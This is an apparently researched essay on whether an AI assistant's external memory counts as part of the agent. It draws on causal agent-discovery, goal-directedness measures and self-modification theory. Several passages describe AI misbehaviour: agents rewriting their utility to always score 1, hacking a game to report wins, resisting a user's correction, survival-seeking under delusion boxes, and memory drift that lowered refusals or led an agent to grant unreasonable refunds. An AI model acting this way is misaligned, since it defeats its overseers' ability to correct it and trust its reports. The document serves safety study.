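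The result changes if we predict the system's whole future and not just its guess. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* counts a subsystem as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and adding anything else makes the prediction worse. A note that nobody edits predicts its own later contents perfectly, which gives it 1 bit. The model and note together also get 1 bit, but their future includes a guess with 0.47 bits of remaining uncertainty. The pair fails the test because it does no better than the note alone, and a measure that rewards persistence will favour files that never change.

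### What to measure in an assistant with a store

Self-prediction may still be useful if treated as a matter of degree. If someone reverses the note between sessions with probability 0.1, its earlier contents provide only 0.53 bits of information about its later contents, and knowing whether the edit happened provides the other 0.47. A heavily edited store would depend more on its environment than a private one would, and no one would have to classify it as inside or outside.

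*Community First Theory* reports such measurements in living cells, estimating how much the future of each *Tetrahymena* cell, a single-celled organism, depended on the cell itself and how much on its siblings. Early on, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to the others. Once there were eight cells, 27% largely determined their own futures, though they remained correlated with their siblings. Some of the coupling returned before the next division.

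For an assistant, researchers would need logs from many customers and sessions that record the store's contents, what retrieval returned, the user's request, outside edits and the assistant's later behaviour. They could then compare how well they can predict that behaviour from the model alone, from the model and its store, and from the model and other candidates such as the user's inbox. They would also have to choose a timescale. The same store could look like part of the agent over an hour, when there might be no outside edits, but like part of its environment over a year, as customers change their minds and administrators delete files.

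Recent work on AI agents uses the vocabulary without taking these measurements. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) gives each agent a blanket that can grow and shrink, but doesn't apply the idea to a language model's store. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) defines a process with an explicit boundary for agents embedded in a computation, and compares it to a Markov blanket.

*MarkovSim* (2026) is closer to the case of a model with a store. It describes a language-model agent that runs engineering simulations and records its work in a structured memory. At set points, the harness replaces the agent's context with a compact summary built from that memory. Future work then depends on the past only through the summary and whatever the agent retrieves. The agent passed 16 of 18 runs, and its context stayed bounded in all of them.

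That separates the past from the future, not the agent from its environment. The note does the same in the two-session example. Once we know W and M, also knowing the decision in session 1 doesn't help us predict the guess in session 2. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* similarly describes memory as the agent's internal belief state, which should ideally keep everything from the history that matters for choosing well. A file on someone else's server could meet that requirement just as well as a hidden state inside the network.

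## Testing for agents by causal intervention

A Markov blanket describes how variables vary together, not what would happen if someone changed one of them. The causal-adaptation test depends on such changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues say that an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues could wrongly count the rock as an agent, because that definition considers only what a system actually does.

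This distinction is useful for external memory, because a record can be helpful by accident, as the fading trail in the grid world was.

### The mouse and its mechanisms

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (its decision D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3.

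D, X and U are object-level variables, which describe what happens on one occasion. Kenton and colleagues give each of them a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, that specifies how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. X̃ is the slipperiness p, Ũ is the cheese probability q, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. A graph that includes both kinds of variable is called a mechanised causal graph.

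Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and can learn only from earlier ones. If someone moves the cheese in a single round, the mouse can't adapt, but if someone changes q to 0.1 for every round, the mouse can learn to go left. Ũ has then affected D̃, so the graph gets an arrow from Ũ to D̃. The graph also gets an arrow from X̃ to D̃, because the mouse would switch sides if the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the wrong side.

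The paper's first algorithm finds these arrows by experiment. For each pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. It then looks for terminal arrows, which show what an agent values for its own sake. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it passes two checks:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when the variables that W directly affects no longer depend on W.
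- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when the variables that V directly affects no longer depend on V.

The arrow from Ũ to D̃ passes both tests, but the arrow from X̃ to D̃ fails the first, because the mouse would have no reason to care about the ice if its own position didn't affect whether it got the cheese.

The second algorithm turns the result into a graph of agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities. In the mouse example, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable.

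Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together give the correct graph under five assumptions. First, each connected group of decisions and utilities makes up exactly one agent and includes at least one decision and one utility. Second, whatever the mechanisms are, every agent plays optimally in every situation, given what the others do. Third, an agent with several equally good rules chooses among them in a fixed order of preference. Fourth, terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions. Fifth, the experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

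The assumption of optimal play is hard for learning systems to meet. In the gravity domain, for example, Q-learning didn't reliably learn to use one bit of memory, so its use of the bit might not respond to changes that a better learner would respond to. The algorithms can still find decisions under the weaker assumption that the relevant rule responds to some change, but they may then label other variables as decisions too.

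### The test applied to two sessions and a note

The following analysis applies Kenton and colleagues' method to memory stores, which their paper doesn't discuss. In the two-session example, X is the customer's preference, D1 is the decision whether to save it, D2 is the later guess, and U1 and U2 are the two sessions' rewards. M is now what the store returns in session 2, so M̃ includes the store's reliability.

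Suppose we change one mechanism at a time, keep the guessing rule fixed, and retrain the assistant until D1 maximizes the reward counted in training.

| Change | D1 if training counts both sessions | D1 if training counts only U1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Save | Do not save |
| The store returns nothing | Do not save | Do not save |
| Saving costs 0.5 instead of 0.1 | Do not save | Do not save |
| Saving earns 0.1 | Save | Save |
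| Every guess in session 2 earns the same | Do not save | Do not save |

When training counts both sessions, breaking the store reduces the total for saving from 0.8 to 0.4, below the 0.5 for not saving. D̃1 therefore responds to M̃, which gives an arrow from M̃ to D̃1. This arrow isn't terminal, because if the guess in session 2 ignored the note, breaking the store would not affect the assistant's decision to save. The terminal arrows run from Ũ1 and Ũ2 to D̃1, and from Ũ2 to D̃2. Since both decisions connect to U2, they belong to one agent.

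If engineers train each session on its own reward, D1 responds to changes in U1 but not in the store or U2. The terminal arrows then pair D1 with U1 and D2 with U2, so the algorithm finds two agents, even if the same network makes both decisions.

In both cases, the database stores and returns notes by the same rules whatever the rewards are, so M is a chance variable, like the mouse's position.

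A retriever trained to return whatever leads to the highest U2 is different. If engineers reversed U2 to reward wrong guesses while the assistant kept trusting its notes, the retriever would do best to return nothing. Its rule responds to U2 because of its output's effects, so its output is a decision. In the Wikipedia system described earlier, training adjusts the encoder for questions but not the one for passages, so the choice of passages would be a decision but the stored text would not.

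Whether the retriever and the assistant are the same agent depends on their rewards. The algorithm identifies them as one agent if both learn from U2, but as separate agents if the retriever learns from something else, such as users' ratings of its search results. SumOne's summariser would also be separate from the agents it serves, because its reward came from reconstructing hidden text, whereas CompactionRL trains its summaries on the same final reward as the rest of the work.

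### Where the note goes in the graph

The labels show which variables are decisions and what those decisions are for, but not which physical parts make up the agent. M can therefore be a chance variable and still be part of the agent, just as the mouse's position is a chance variable even though it describes the mouse's own body.

The method does favour the environment framing in one way. In the agent framing, saving a note changes the assistant that will act in session 2, which suggests an arrow from D1 to D̃2. The first algorithm returns an error if it finds an arrow like this, from an object-level variable to a mechanism. In the environment framing, the assistant observes the note, and its rule for reading notes can stay the same whatever the note contains, so this error doesn't arise.

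An appendix to the paper shows how to handle a similar arrow. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the rewards, so its rule in round 2 depends on its choice and reward in round 1. Kenton and colleagues remove the first round's choice and reward from the graph, which leaves an arrow between mechanisms. If we did the same with the two sessions, we would remove D1, the decision we wanted to study.

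Leaving out variables can also change the labels of those that remain. The paper's example is a graph with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. The blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the reading is a utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the correctness of the reading makes it the utility. The note's label changes in the same way when training counts both sessions.

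| Variables in the graph | Label for M |
|---|---|
| X, D1, M, D2, U1, U2 | Chance |
| D1, M | Utility |
| X, M, D2, U2 | Decision |

In the second row, the assistant stops saving when the store stops working. The graph contains no later variable that could explain why, so the assistant appears to value the note for its own sake. In the third row, D1 has become part of M's mechanism, so M appears to adapt to U2.

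### Frozen models that read the news

The results above depend on retraining the assistant after each change. Kenton and colleagues point out that an existing thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it isn't an agent by their definition. The thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where a trained policy usually fails the test because it no longer changes, but the policy and its training process together pass. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

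A deployed assistant with frozen parameters would fail the test if it kept saving notes after its memory store broke. The system that passes includes the training software, and perhaps the engineers who decide when to retrain. The test therefore gives more reason to count the training process as part of the agent than to count the store, which is an odd result for anyone who hoped it would locate the agent's boundary.

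However, a frozen language model may stop saving notes if its context includes a notice that the store is down. If we treat the notice as one more observation, the assistant follows the same fixed rule as before and fails the test. If we instead treat D̃1 as the way the assistant behaves after it reads the notice, D̃1 changes with the store and the assistant passes. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because we can easily tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. It would be hard to justify treating a notice to a person as a change of policy but a notice to a model as only an observation.

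In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A cold person can quickly put on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. They note that language models can learn some things from the prompt, and suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts to different changes.

External memory can make a frozen model more adaptable. Suppose the assistant keeps a separate, reliable log of whether the store returned each note. A store that works 80% of the time has a one-in-ten-million chance of failing ten times in a row, so an assistant that read ten straight failures in the log might sensibly stop saving notes. Without the log, it would never notice the failures, because its context clears after each session. Since the model adapts to the broken store only when it has the log, the test gives some support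 to the agent framing for this log.

The system also has to be able to find out about the change. If the store breaks without warning, an assistant in session 1 will save its note as usual, even if its only reason for saving is to help in session 2. The experimenter therefore can't conclude from the assistant's unchanged behavior that it is indifferent to the later session.

### When the algorithm miscounts agents

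Some of the paper's examples violate the assumption that each connected group of decisions and utilities is one agent. In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it can learn only by watching the human. The two share a utility, so the algorithm wrongly treats them as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this in later work.

The algorithm grouped D1 and D2 by the same rule, which makes that result less impressive. It would also find one agent if a different company's model handled session 2, as long as both models learned from the combined reward. It can show that the two decisions serve the same goal, but not that the same assistant makes them.

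The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the graph includes. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that prediction is to the actual reward, so the algorithm finds two agents. If the graph leaves out the critic and its predictions, the algorithm finds only one, which tries to increase the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs. They reject a third, in which the critic is the only agent, because it wrongly suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

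Detailed graphs also require many experiments. The two-session example has six variables and six mechanisms, which makes 132 ordered pairs to check. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 1,024 ways to set the other ten for each pair. When asked about this problem, Kenton suggested combining variables when there are too many. He expected that this wouldn't affect whether the method found any agency, but that it could change how many agents it found and which variables counted as decisions.

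The algorithm also misses one way an agent can benefit from its decisions. Suppose an assistant's notes help only a colleague, who in return leaves better notes for assistants that are generally helpful. The assistant's reward depends on its general rule for writing notes, not on any single note. In a case like this, the algorithm labels the assistant's decision and utility as chance variables.

The paper's example of a content recommender shows how a system can adapt to something that doesn't seem to be part of its reward. The recommender earns reward for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so it appears to have no reason to change those opinions. But if engineers built the model from past user data, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and so the recommender's policy. The same could happen with an assistant that saves notes.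 Engineers could train session 1 on its own reward plus a forecast of later satisfaction based on records of past sessions. If the note store broke, the forecast for saving would eventually fall. The assistant would then adapt to session 2 even though training never counted U2 directly.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Ryan Carey, commenting on zac_kenton's (2022) forum post about the paper, wrote that the definition works well when variables divide neatly into object-level variables and mechanisms. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the earlier paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. The same model of a mouse can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. They also object that the algorithm gives an all-or-nothing answer.

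Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. For one decision D with n options, the score of a policy π for a utility U is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[log π*(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n)]

The maximum is over a set of model policies π*. Each policy reaches a particular level of success at U and is otherwise as random as possible, so the set covers both competent and incompetent agents.

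Suppose a mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy does the same, and its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess between two options gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for two options.

We can score the decision to save a note in the same way. An assistant that always saves gets 0.69 for the combined reward. It also gets 0.69 for U1 alone, because saving is always the worse choice for U1, and MEG gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a signed version of MEG would make the score for U1 negative. If the store returned nothing, the score for U2 would be zero, because a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't influence.

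One of their theorems is relevant to myopia. If a decision affects a distant outcome only through some earlier variables, it must score at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. Evidence that an assistant cares about next month should therefore already be visible in how it affects tomorrow. So researchers can look for signs of long-term goals in the note at the end of session 1, without waiting for session 2. But a high score for the note wouldn't show that the assistant cares about session 2, since engineers might have rewarded it just for writing notes.

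MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only in a small grid world with a cliff. The best policy's score for the task's own reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when the goal grew from one square to four, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. MEG also depends on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, so a language model would look highly goal-directed towards whatever text it produces, including its notes. And because MEG is based only on behaviour in the usual conditions, it may pick out a goal that happens to fit that behaviour instead of the real one. The researchers suggest that applying MEG after interventions, as in *Discovering Agents*, might help.

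### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring a system's agency requires first making some choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on an arbitrary choice.

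"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" supports its claim about the agent's boundary with Jiang's work and Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or not, depending on the activity. For the source of action, it cites Kenton and colleagues' finding that the same system can contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another. Any behaviour fits some goal, and even a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, so a further principle is needed to decide which goals count. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the way it maps inputs to outputs has to change. The disagreement over whether a frozen model adapts when it reads that the store is down comes from this choice.

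Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They make a good case that these choices are unavoidable, but "arbitrary" seems too strong. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant saves notes for the sake of later sessions needs a graph that extends past the note to those sessions. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that a frame's power to predict or explain could be a reason to choose it.

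Their account also limits what we can learn about external memory from a causal test. We have to draw the boundary before we can test whether the system inside it acts, has goals and adapts. We can run the test on the model alone and on the model with its store, and find that one adapts to something the other doesn't, as with the log of failed notes. But the result holds only for the variables in the graph. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his grass with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he can still walk around his garden. Similarly, an assistant with a broken store has no influence on session 2 in the two-session graph, but it might still be able to email itself a reminder.

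## Agents that can rewrite themselves

In the agent framing, an assistant that saves a note changes itself. To make this exact, let π(o, m) be what a memoryless policy does on observation o when the memory contains m. For a fixed m, this is a memoryless policy π_m that depends only on o. A policy that reads a memory is therefore a family of memoryless policies, one for each possible content of the memory, and writing m′ to memory selects π_m′ as the policy for the next step.

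The cart's bit gives a family of two policies, one for the outward trip and one for the return. A language model's family is much larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible notes of 1,000 tokens, though many would not change what the model does.

### Choosing the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, built a theory of self-modification on the same structure. In their model, each action is a pair (ǎ_t, p_{t+1}). The first part is an ordinary action on the world, and the second is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. A fixed function ι says which policy each name stands for. (A counting argument shows that some policies must go without names.)

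If we treat memory contents as names of policies, so that ι(m) = π_m, then the cart's pair of a move and a write is an action of this kind. Leaving the bit unchanged is like a policy naming itself as its successor. If the memory had only one possible content, the agent would be the standard one, which can't modify itself.

The match isn't perfect, because policies in this model receive the whole history of actions and observations, while π_m receives only the current observation. Because their policies take the whole history into account, Everitt and colleagues say that Q-learning and SARSA do not modify themselves. The learner's response to a given state changes as it learns, but it follows one unchanging rule from histories to actions. An assistant whose notes depend only on its own past actions and observations also follows one such rule. Whether it modifies itself therefore depends on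 whether "policy" means its response to the current input or to its whole history.

A second version of the model lets the agent choose its next utility function, which scores how well things have gone. In the example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that makes its utility function return a perfect score of 1 whatever happens, which leaves it no reason to play well.

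### Three ways to value the future

Whether an agent would use that bug depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three methods, each of which adds the utility of the next outcome to the discounted value of what follows. The methods differ in whose utility function and whose policy the agent uses.

A hedonistic agent evaluates future outcomes with the utility function it will have at that time. Changing that function to always return 1 gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, so the change is always optimal for this agent. An ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function but assumes its current policy will keep making the decisions. It predicts the same future whichever successor it chooses, so it is indifferent between them and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts what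 its successor will do.

The two-session example can show the difference if we change it slightly. Suppose that writing is free and the store is reliable, but one customer in ten switches preference between sessions. The assistant knows the customer's current preference and can leave one of three notes or none. One note misleads the later session about the preference. Another misleads it about success, by telling it to count every guess as right. The table gives the reward that each kind of assistant would expect from session 2. (The hedonistic column uses a variant in which the agent predicts its successor's actions correctly.)

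| Note left for session 2 | Realistic | Ignorant | Hedonistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true preference | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The opposite preference | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Count every guess as right" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The realistic assistant saves a true note. The ignorant one assumes it will still see the preference when it makes the later guess, so it has no reason to prefer a true note to a false one. The hedonistic one leaves the instruction to count every guess as right, although half its guesses will then be wrong.

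### What the theorem for realistic agents assumes

Everitt and colleagues' main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent named a successor that would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so naming that successor would lower the expected total utility, and an optimal policy would have named a better one. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

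The theorem covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a successor may be terrible in situations that its predecessor prevented. It also requires that a modification affect the agent's beliefs about what it will observe next, and the utility of an outcome, only through later actions. The cart's bit meets this condition because only the policy reads it. A note in a shared store may not, since a colleague could read and act on it before session 2.

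The agent must also know which policy each name stands for. An assistant that writes "Acme is sensitive about billing" can't be sure how a later session will interpret it. Everitt and colleagues say the next step is to replace knowledge of what the names mean with a general ability to learn what modifications do. Even an idealised agent may find it hard to reason about its successors. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that a system with too much power to reason about itself becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while one with too little can't approve obviously good ones.

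A realistic agent is safe only by the standard of its original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong and tried to correct it, the agent would resist. A realistic assistant might try to stop a user from correcting a note if it expected the correction to lower its score. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its own observations. The realistic chess player would refuse to change its utility function, but it might hack the chess program to report wins.

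### AIXI without a private memory

Much of this theory starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they exist outside their environments and interact with them only through fixed channels. AIXI's history is private and complete, and nothing in the environment can change it.

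Orseau and Ring relaxed these assumptions one at a time. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), they let the agent modify its own code and gave the environment read-only access to that code. The environment can then make rewards depend on the agent's current code. In one such offer, which they call the Simpleton Gambit, the agent can get the largest available reward only by making itself unable to do anything except a default action (LessWrong, *Simpleton Gambit*). An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it was wrong about the offer, it gets very little and can no longer do anything about it.

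A memory write could have the same effect. The cart could set its memory to a value at which the policy always drives left. An assistant could save an instruction to answer every future request with "no action needed", although in this case an administrator can delete the instruction.

In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau let the environment both read and write the agent's code, and gave the agent a "delusion box" that lets it change its own inputs. The reinforcement-learning agent then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

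In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring next considered agents whose memory can be modified but whose code cannot. They place the memory in the environment, which gives the agent a complete history at every step and may have altered it. They begin with agents that, like AIXI, assume this history is accurate.

A deterministic agent can detect some forgeries by working out what it would have done at each point in the recorded history. If the record shows a different action, the record is false. But an environment can evade this check by letting the history grow unaltered for a while, cutting off the most recent part, changing the last remaining observation and starting again. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken, so the agent never detects the forgery, however often this happens.

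A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, because the history would be too short. Orseau and Ring argue that a clock still wouldn't protect a reinforcement-learning agent or one that tries to predict its observations, because in some environments both eventually become predictable. The environment can then compute what the agent would have done in an invented past and write a matching history of the right length. An agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake appears harder to fool, because its actions stay unpredictable. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could deceive such an agent only finitely many times. These arguments about clocks are informal, and they point out a gap in the last one themselves.

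### Acting without knowing the past

Orseau and Ring also prove that random choice can beat any deterministic policy when the environment controls the memory. Suppose an agent has two actions. The environment shows it the same memory at the first two steps after the start and records its action at the first. From then on, the environment gives a reward of 1 only when the agent takes the other action, and resets the memory whenever the agent repeats the recorded one. A deterministic agent always sees the same memory, so it repeats its action and gets no reward. An agent that tosses a coin gets 0.5 per step in the long run. Random choice also helped the cart when it had no bit.

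An agent that knows its memory may be false has a harder problem. It has to ask which environments could have produced the memory it now sees, without knowing how many steps have passed. For an agent that only watches, Orseau and Ring propose

ρ*(m) = Σ_q w_q × (1/Γ) Σ_t γ_t

where w_q is the prior weight of environment q, the second sum includes only the times t at which q produces memory m, γ_t gives less weight to later times, and Γ is the sum of all the γ_t. Once the agent also acts, the calculation threatens to go on forever, because to judge its past the agent must work out what it would have done from every earlier memory, each of which raises the same question. They avoid this by averaging over all the sequences of actions it could have taken.

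Suppose the memory contains twenty 1s. The environment may have accurately recorded the agent's actions, or it may print 1s whatever the agent does. Only about one in a million sequences of twenty binary actions consists entirely of 1s, so if the two environments have equal prior weight, the agent should strongly favour the second. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign such probabilities.

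Orseau and Ring's check on past actions would be of little use to an assistant. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so many different records are consistent with its policy, and they leave open how a random agent could verify its history. The check also could not show whether a customer said "Acme prefers email" or "Acme prefers telephone", because the assistant would have saved either statement if it had heard it.

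These results place memory in the environment, but they also support the idea that writing to memory selects a policy. Orseau and Ring keep the agent's code fixed and still conclude that altering its memory might be "a particularly effective way of modifying the behavior of an AGI". Their *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) defines intelligence for an agent that the environment computes and can modify, so no part of the agent is protected from the environment.

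### Language models that accumulate experience

Some researchers now build language-model agents that improve by saving what they learn from each task. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, count this as a change in the agent. They write the agent's policy as π_θ with θ = (M, mem, T, W), where M is the language model, mem the memory, T the set of tools and W the workflow. After each task, an update rule produces a new θ from the record of the task and the feedback. Changing the memory therefore changes the policy's parameters, even if the neural network's weights stay the same.

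They use "misevolution" for updates that lead to unintended harm. In their main memory experiment, the coding agent SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context.

| Memory | Refused | Harmful request succeeded |
|---|---|---|
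| None | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Strategies from three rounds | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| The same, labelled as reference only | 66.9% | 13.1% |

With the strategies, about a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a success, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harm. The label in the last row, an instruction for the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, recovered less than a third of the lost refusals. The comparison doesn't show why the strategies reduced refusals, since any long block of coding advice might make a model more likely to write code when it should refuse.

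SE-Agent resembles the ignorant agent in one respect. It saved strategies because they might help with software problems, without considering how they would affect its response to a harmful request.

A second experiment used 40 handwritten histories from sales, service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one case, a medical assistant that had received good feedback for reassuring people told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Seven models gave unsafe responses in an average of 71.8% of cases with these histories in memory, and in no cases without them. The researchers designed the histories to elicit unsafe responses, so the rate measures how easily a bad history can mislead a model, not how often such histories arise.

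Shao and colleagues also let a simulated service agent build its own history over 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. It behaved stably until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. Ten queries is a small test, but this association may explain the change. A realistic agent might have saved the same lesson if its utility function were the customer's rating. That would count as a success under the theorem, which takes the original utility function as given.

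### Later tests of memory drift

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses Shao and colleagues' measure to compare models with and without memories of highly rated interactions. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests models with memories that researchers constructed to look like the result of earlier drift. When the researchers removed these memories and asked the same questions, harmful responses became much less common. Models were also vulnerable with A-MEM, a more elaborate memory system. These results support the claim that bad memories can make a model less safe, but because the memories were constructed, they don't show how often ordinary use would produce such memories.

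Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, used neutral memories as a control, which the SE-Agent comparison lacked. They gave eight models memories of a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then tasks where those traits should not have affected the model's choice of tool settings. The settings got worse at rates between 0.38 and 0.83 with these memories, but only between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral ones, so the content of a memory matters, not just its presence. They repeatedly refined the 105 scenarios to bring out the problem, so the rates are probably higher than in normal use.

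Changes over time are harder to attribute to memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines whether accumulating harmless memories over many tasks is enough to make an agent less safe. On a stream of emails, risk rose over time for agents both with and without memory, so the trend came from the emails. If the study had followed only the agents with memory, the rise would have looked like an effect of memory.

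*When Should Agents Remember* (2026) looks at single updates instead, and classifies 2.8% of them as harmful on a set of short programming problems and 13.1% on a test of memory for long conversations. At either rate, an agent that makes hundreds of updates will probably make some harmful ones.

Watching the text of the memory may not be enough to catch these. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the distance between vectors representing the current memory and a trusted record. This could detect a preference that gets stronger each time software summarises it. It might miss the refund, which was an accurate record of a real event and a tiny part of the history.

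### Frozen weights

None of these memory experiments changed a weight, which is a good reason to doubt that "self-modification" is the right word. A write selects among behaviours that training has already fixed and can't add new ones. With three observations and two moves, there are eight deterministic ways to drive the cart without memory, and the bit switches between two of them. Training could replace those two with any others, which no sequence of writes could do.

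However, the agents in Everitt and colleagues' theory also select from a fixed collection, because the set of names and the function ι never change. Everitt and colleagues suggest computer programs as the names and a program interpreter as ι. A program that rewrites its own source code only changes which text a fixed interpreter will run next, yet people readily call that self-modification. Even a network's weights select one function from all those its architecture can compute.

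Whether a write selects a policy or changes the set of available policies therefore depends on what we hold fixed. It may be more useful to ask how many policies a write can select from. A single bit lets the cart switch between two, while rewriting source code can make an agent do anything a computer can do. A language model's notes are somewhere in between, and nobody has a list of the behaviours they could produce.

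Weights and notes also differ in practice. When Shao and colleagues tracked models that retrained themselves on their own data, safety declined gradually, whereas the service agent's memory changed its behaviour suddenly after one incident. Notes are also easier to undo selectively, because someone can delete the refund record and keep the rest, but there is no comparable way to remove one lesson from a network. Further safety training on one self-trained model raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

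The objection is right that saving a note doesn't modify the network, but a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay frozen. Qwen3-Coder refused 99.4% of harmful requests in one case and 54.4% in another, with the same weights. A safety test with an empty memory examines the assistant in a state it may never return to after its first day of use. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every self-modification, testing the changed component before it goes live, and keeping a safe version to return to. Developers already do much of this for new weights, which arrive every few months. A memory store can change after every conversation, so they would have to test far more often or let some changes through untested.

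## Agents trained to care about one episode only

Some safety researchers propose training an agent to care only about the current episode, so that it has no reason to plan for later ones. A memory store that persists after an episode gives such an agent a way to affect the next one. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on which behavior is rewarded in training, and that may not be the behavior the designers intended to reward.

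### Keeping the memory between episodes

Toro Icarte and colleagues keep episodes separate by resetting the memory at the start of each one. If engineers leave the old contents in place, the episodes become parts of one longer process, even if the engineers still total the reward for each episode separately.

In the agent framing, the agent itself continues from one episode to the next. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) deliberately built such an agent in *RL²*. They gave a recurrent network a series of episodes in the same randomly chosen problem, such as a maze with a fixed layout, and called the series a trial. The network keeps its hidden state between episodes and loses it only between trials. Its input includes a flag that marks the end of each episode, so it can detect when an episode ends without losing what it has learned.

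Training maximises the total reward over a trial. In the maze, the best strategy is to explore efficiently in the first episode and head straight for the target in later ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that this objective implicitly requires fast exploration, because what the network learns early raises its reward in the remaining episodes. If an episode is the stretch over which training adds up reward, then the whole trial is one episode, although Duan and colleagues use the word for each part of the trial. They tried resetting part of the hidden state after each maze run and found no improvement.

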